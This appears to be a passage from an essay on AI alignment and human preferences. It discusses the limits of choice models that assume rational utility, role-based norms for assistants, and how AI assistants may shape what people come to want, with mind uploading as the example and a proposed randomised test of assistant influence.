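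*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

This model cannot represent a missing preference. Suppose someone must choose between uploading and an ordinary life, and they choose each half the time. If β is above zero, the model implies that both are worth exactly the same to them, and it predicts that a small improvement to either option would make them choose that one more than half the time. Someone who has no ranking of the two might still choose at random after the improvement. An AI that relied on the model would mistake that person's missing preference for indifference.

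Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. They propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate these norms.

A good assistant could help someone think about uploading without first establishing what they prefer. It could explain the arguments on both sides, point out which steps are irreversible and avoid pressing for an answer. This seems a real advantage, but people would also have to agree on whether an AI may help build an uploaded society, and those negotiating the norms might have no settled view about that either.

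In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. They warn that this can reduce complicated ideas to choices between two options. Such choices are particularly bad at showing when someone has no preference.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preferences as central to AI alignment but deny that they are a fixed target. They point out that AI systems already influence what people want, for example by recommending videos. In their view, designers should control how a system changes people's preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection.

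Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. If so, AI systems could have an especially large influence on what people think of worlds they have never considered. Suppose a woman spends five years talking to an AI assistant about uploading, and ends up wanting it and approving of how she came to want it. Her approval is reassuring, but a different assistant might have led her to reject uploading and be just as happy with that decision. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to assistants that present the same facts and arguments in different orders. If people's final views depended on which assistant they had, the assistants would have helped create those views, even if every user was satisfied with the result.
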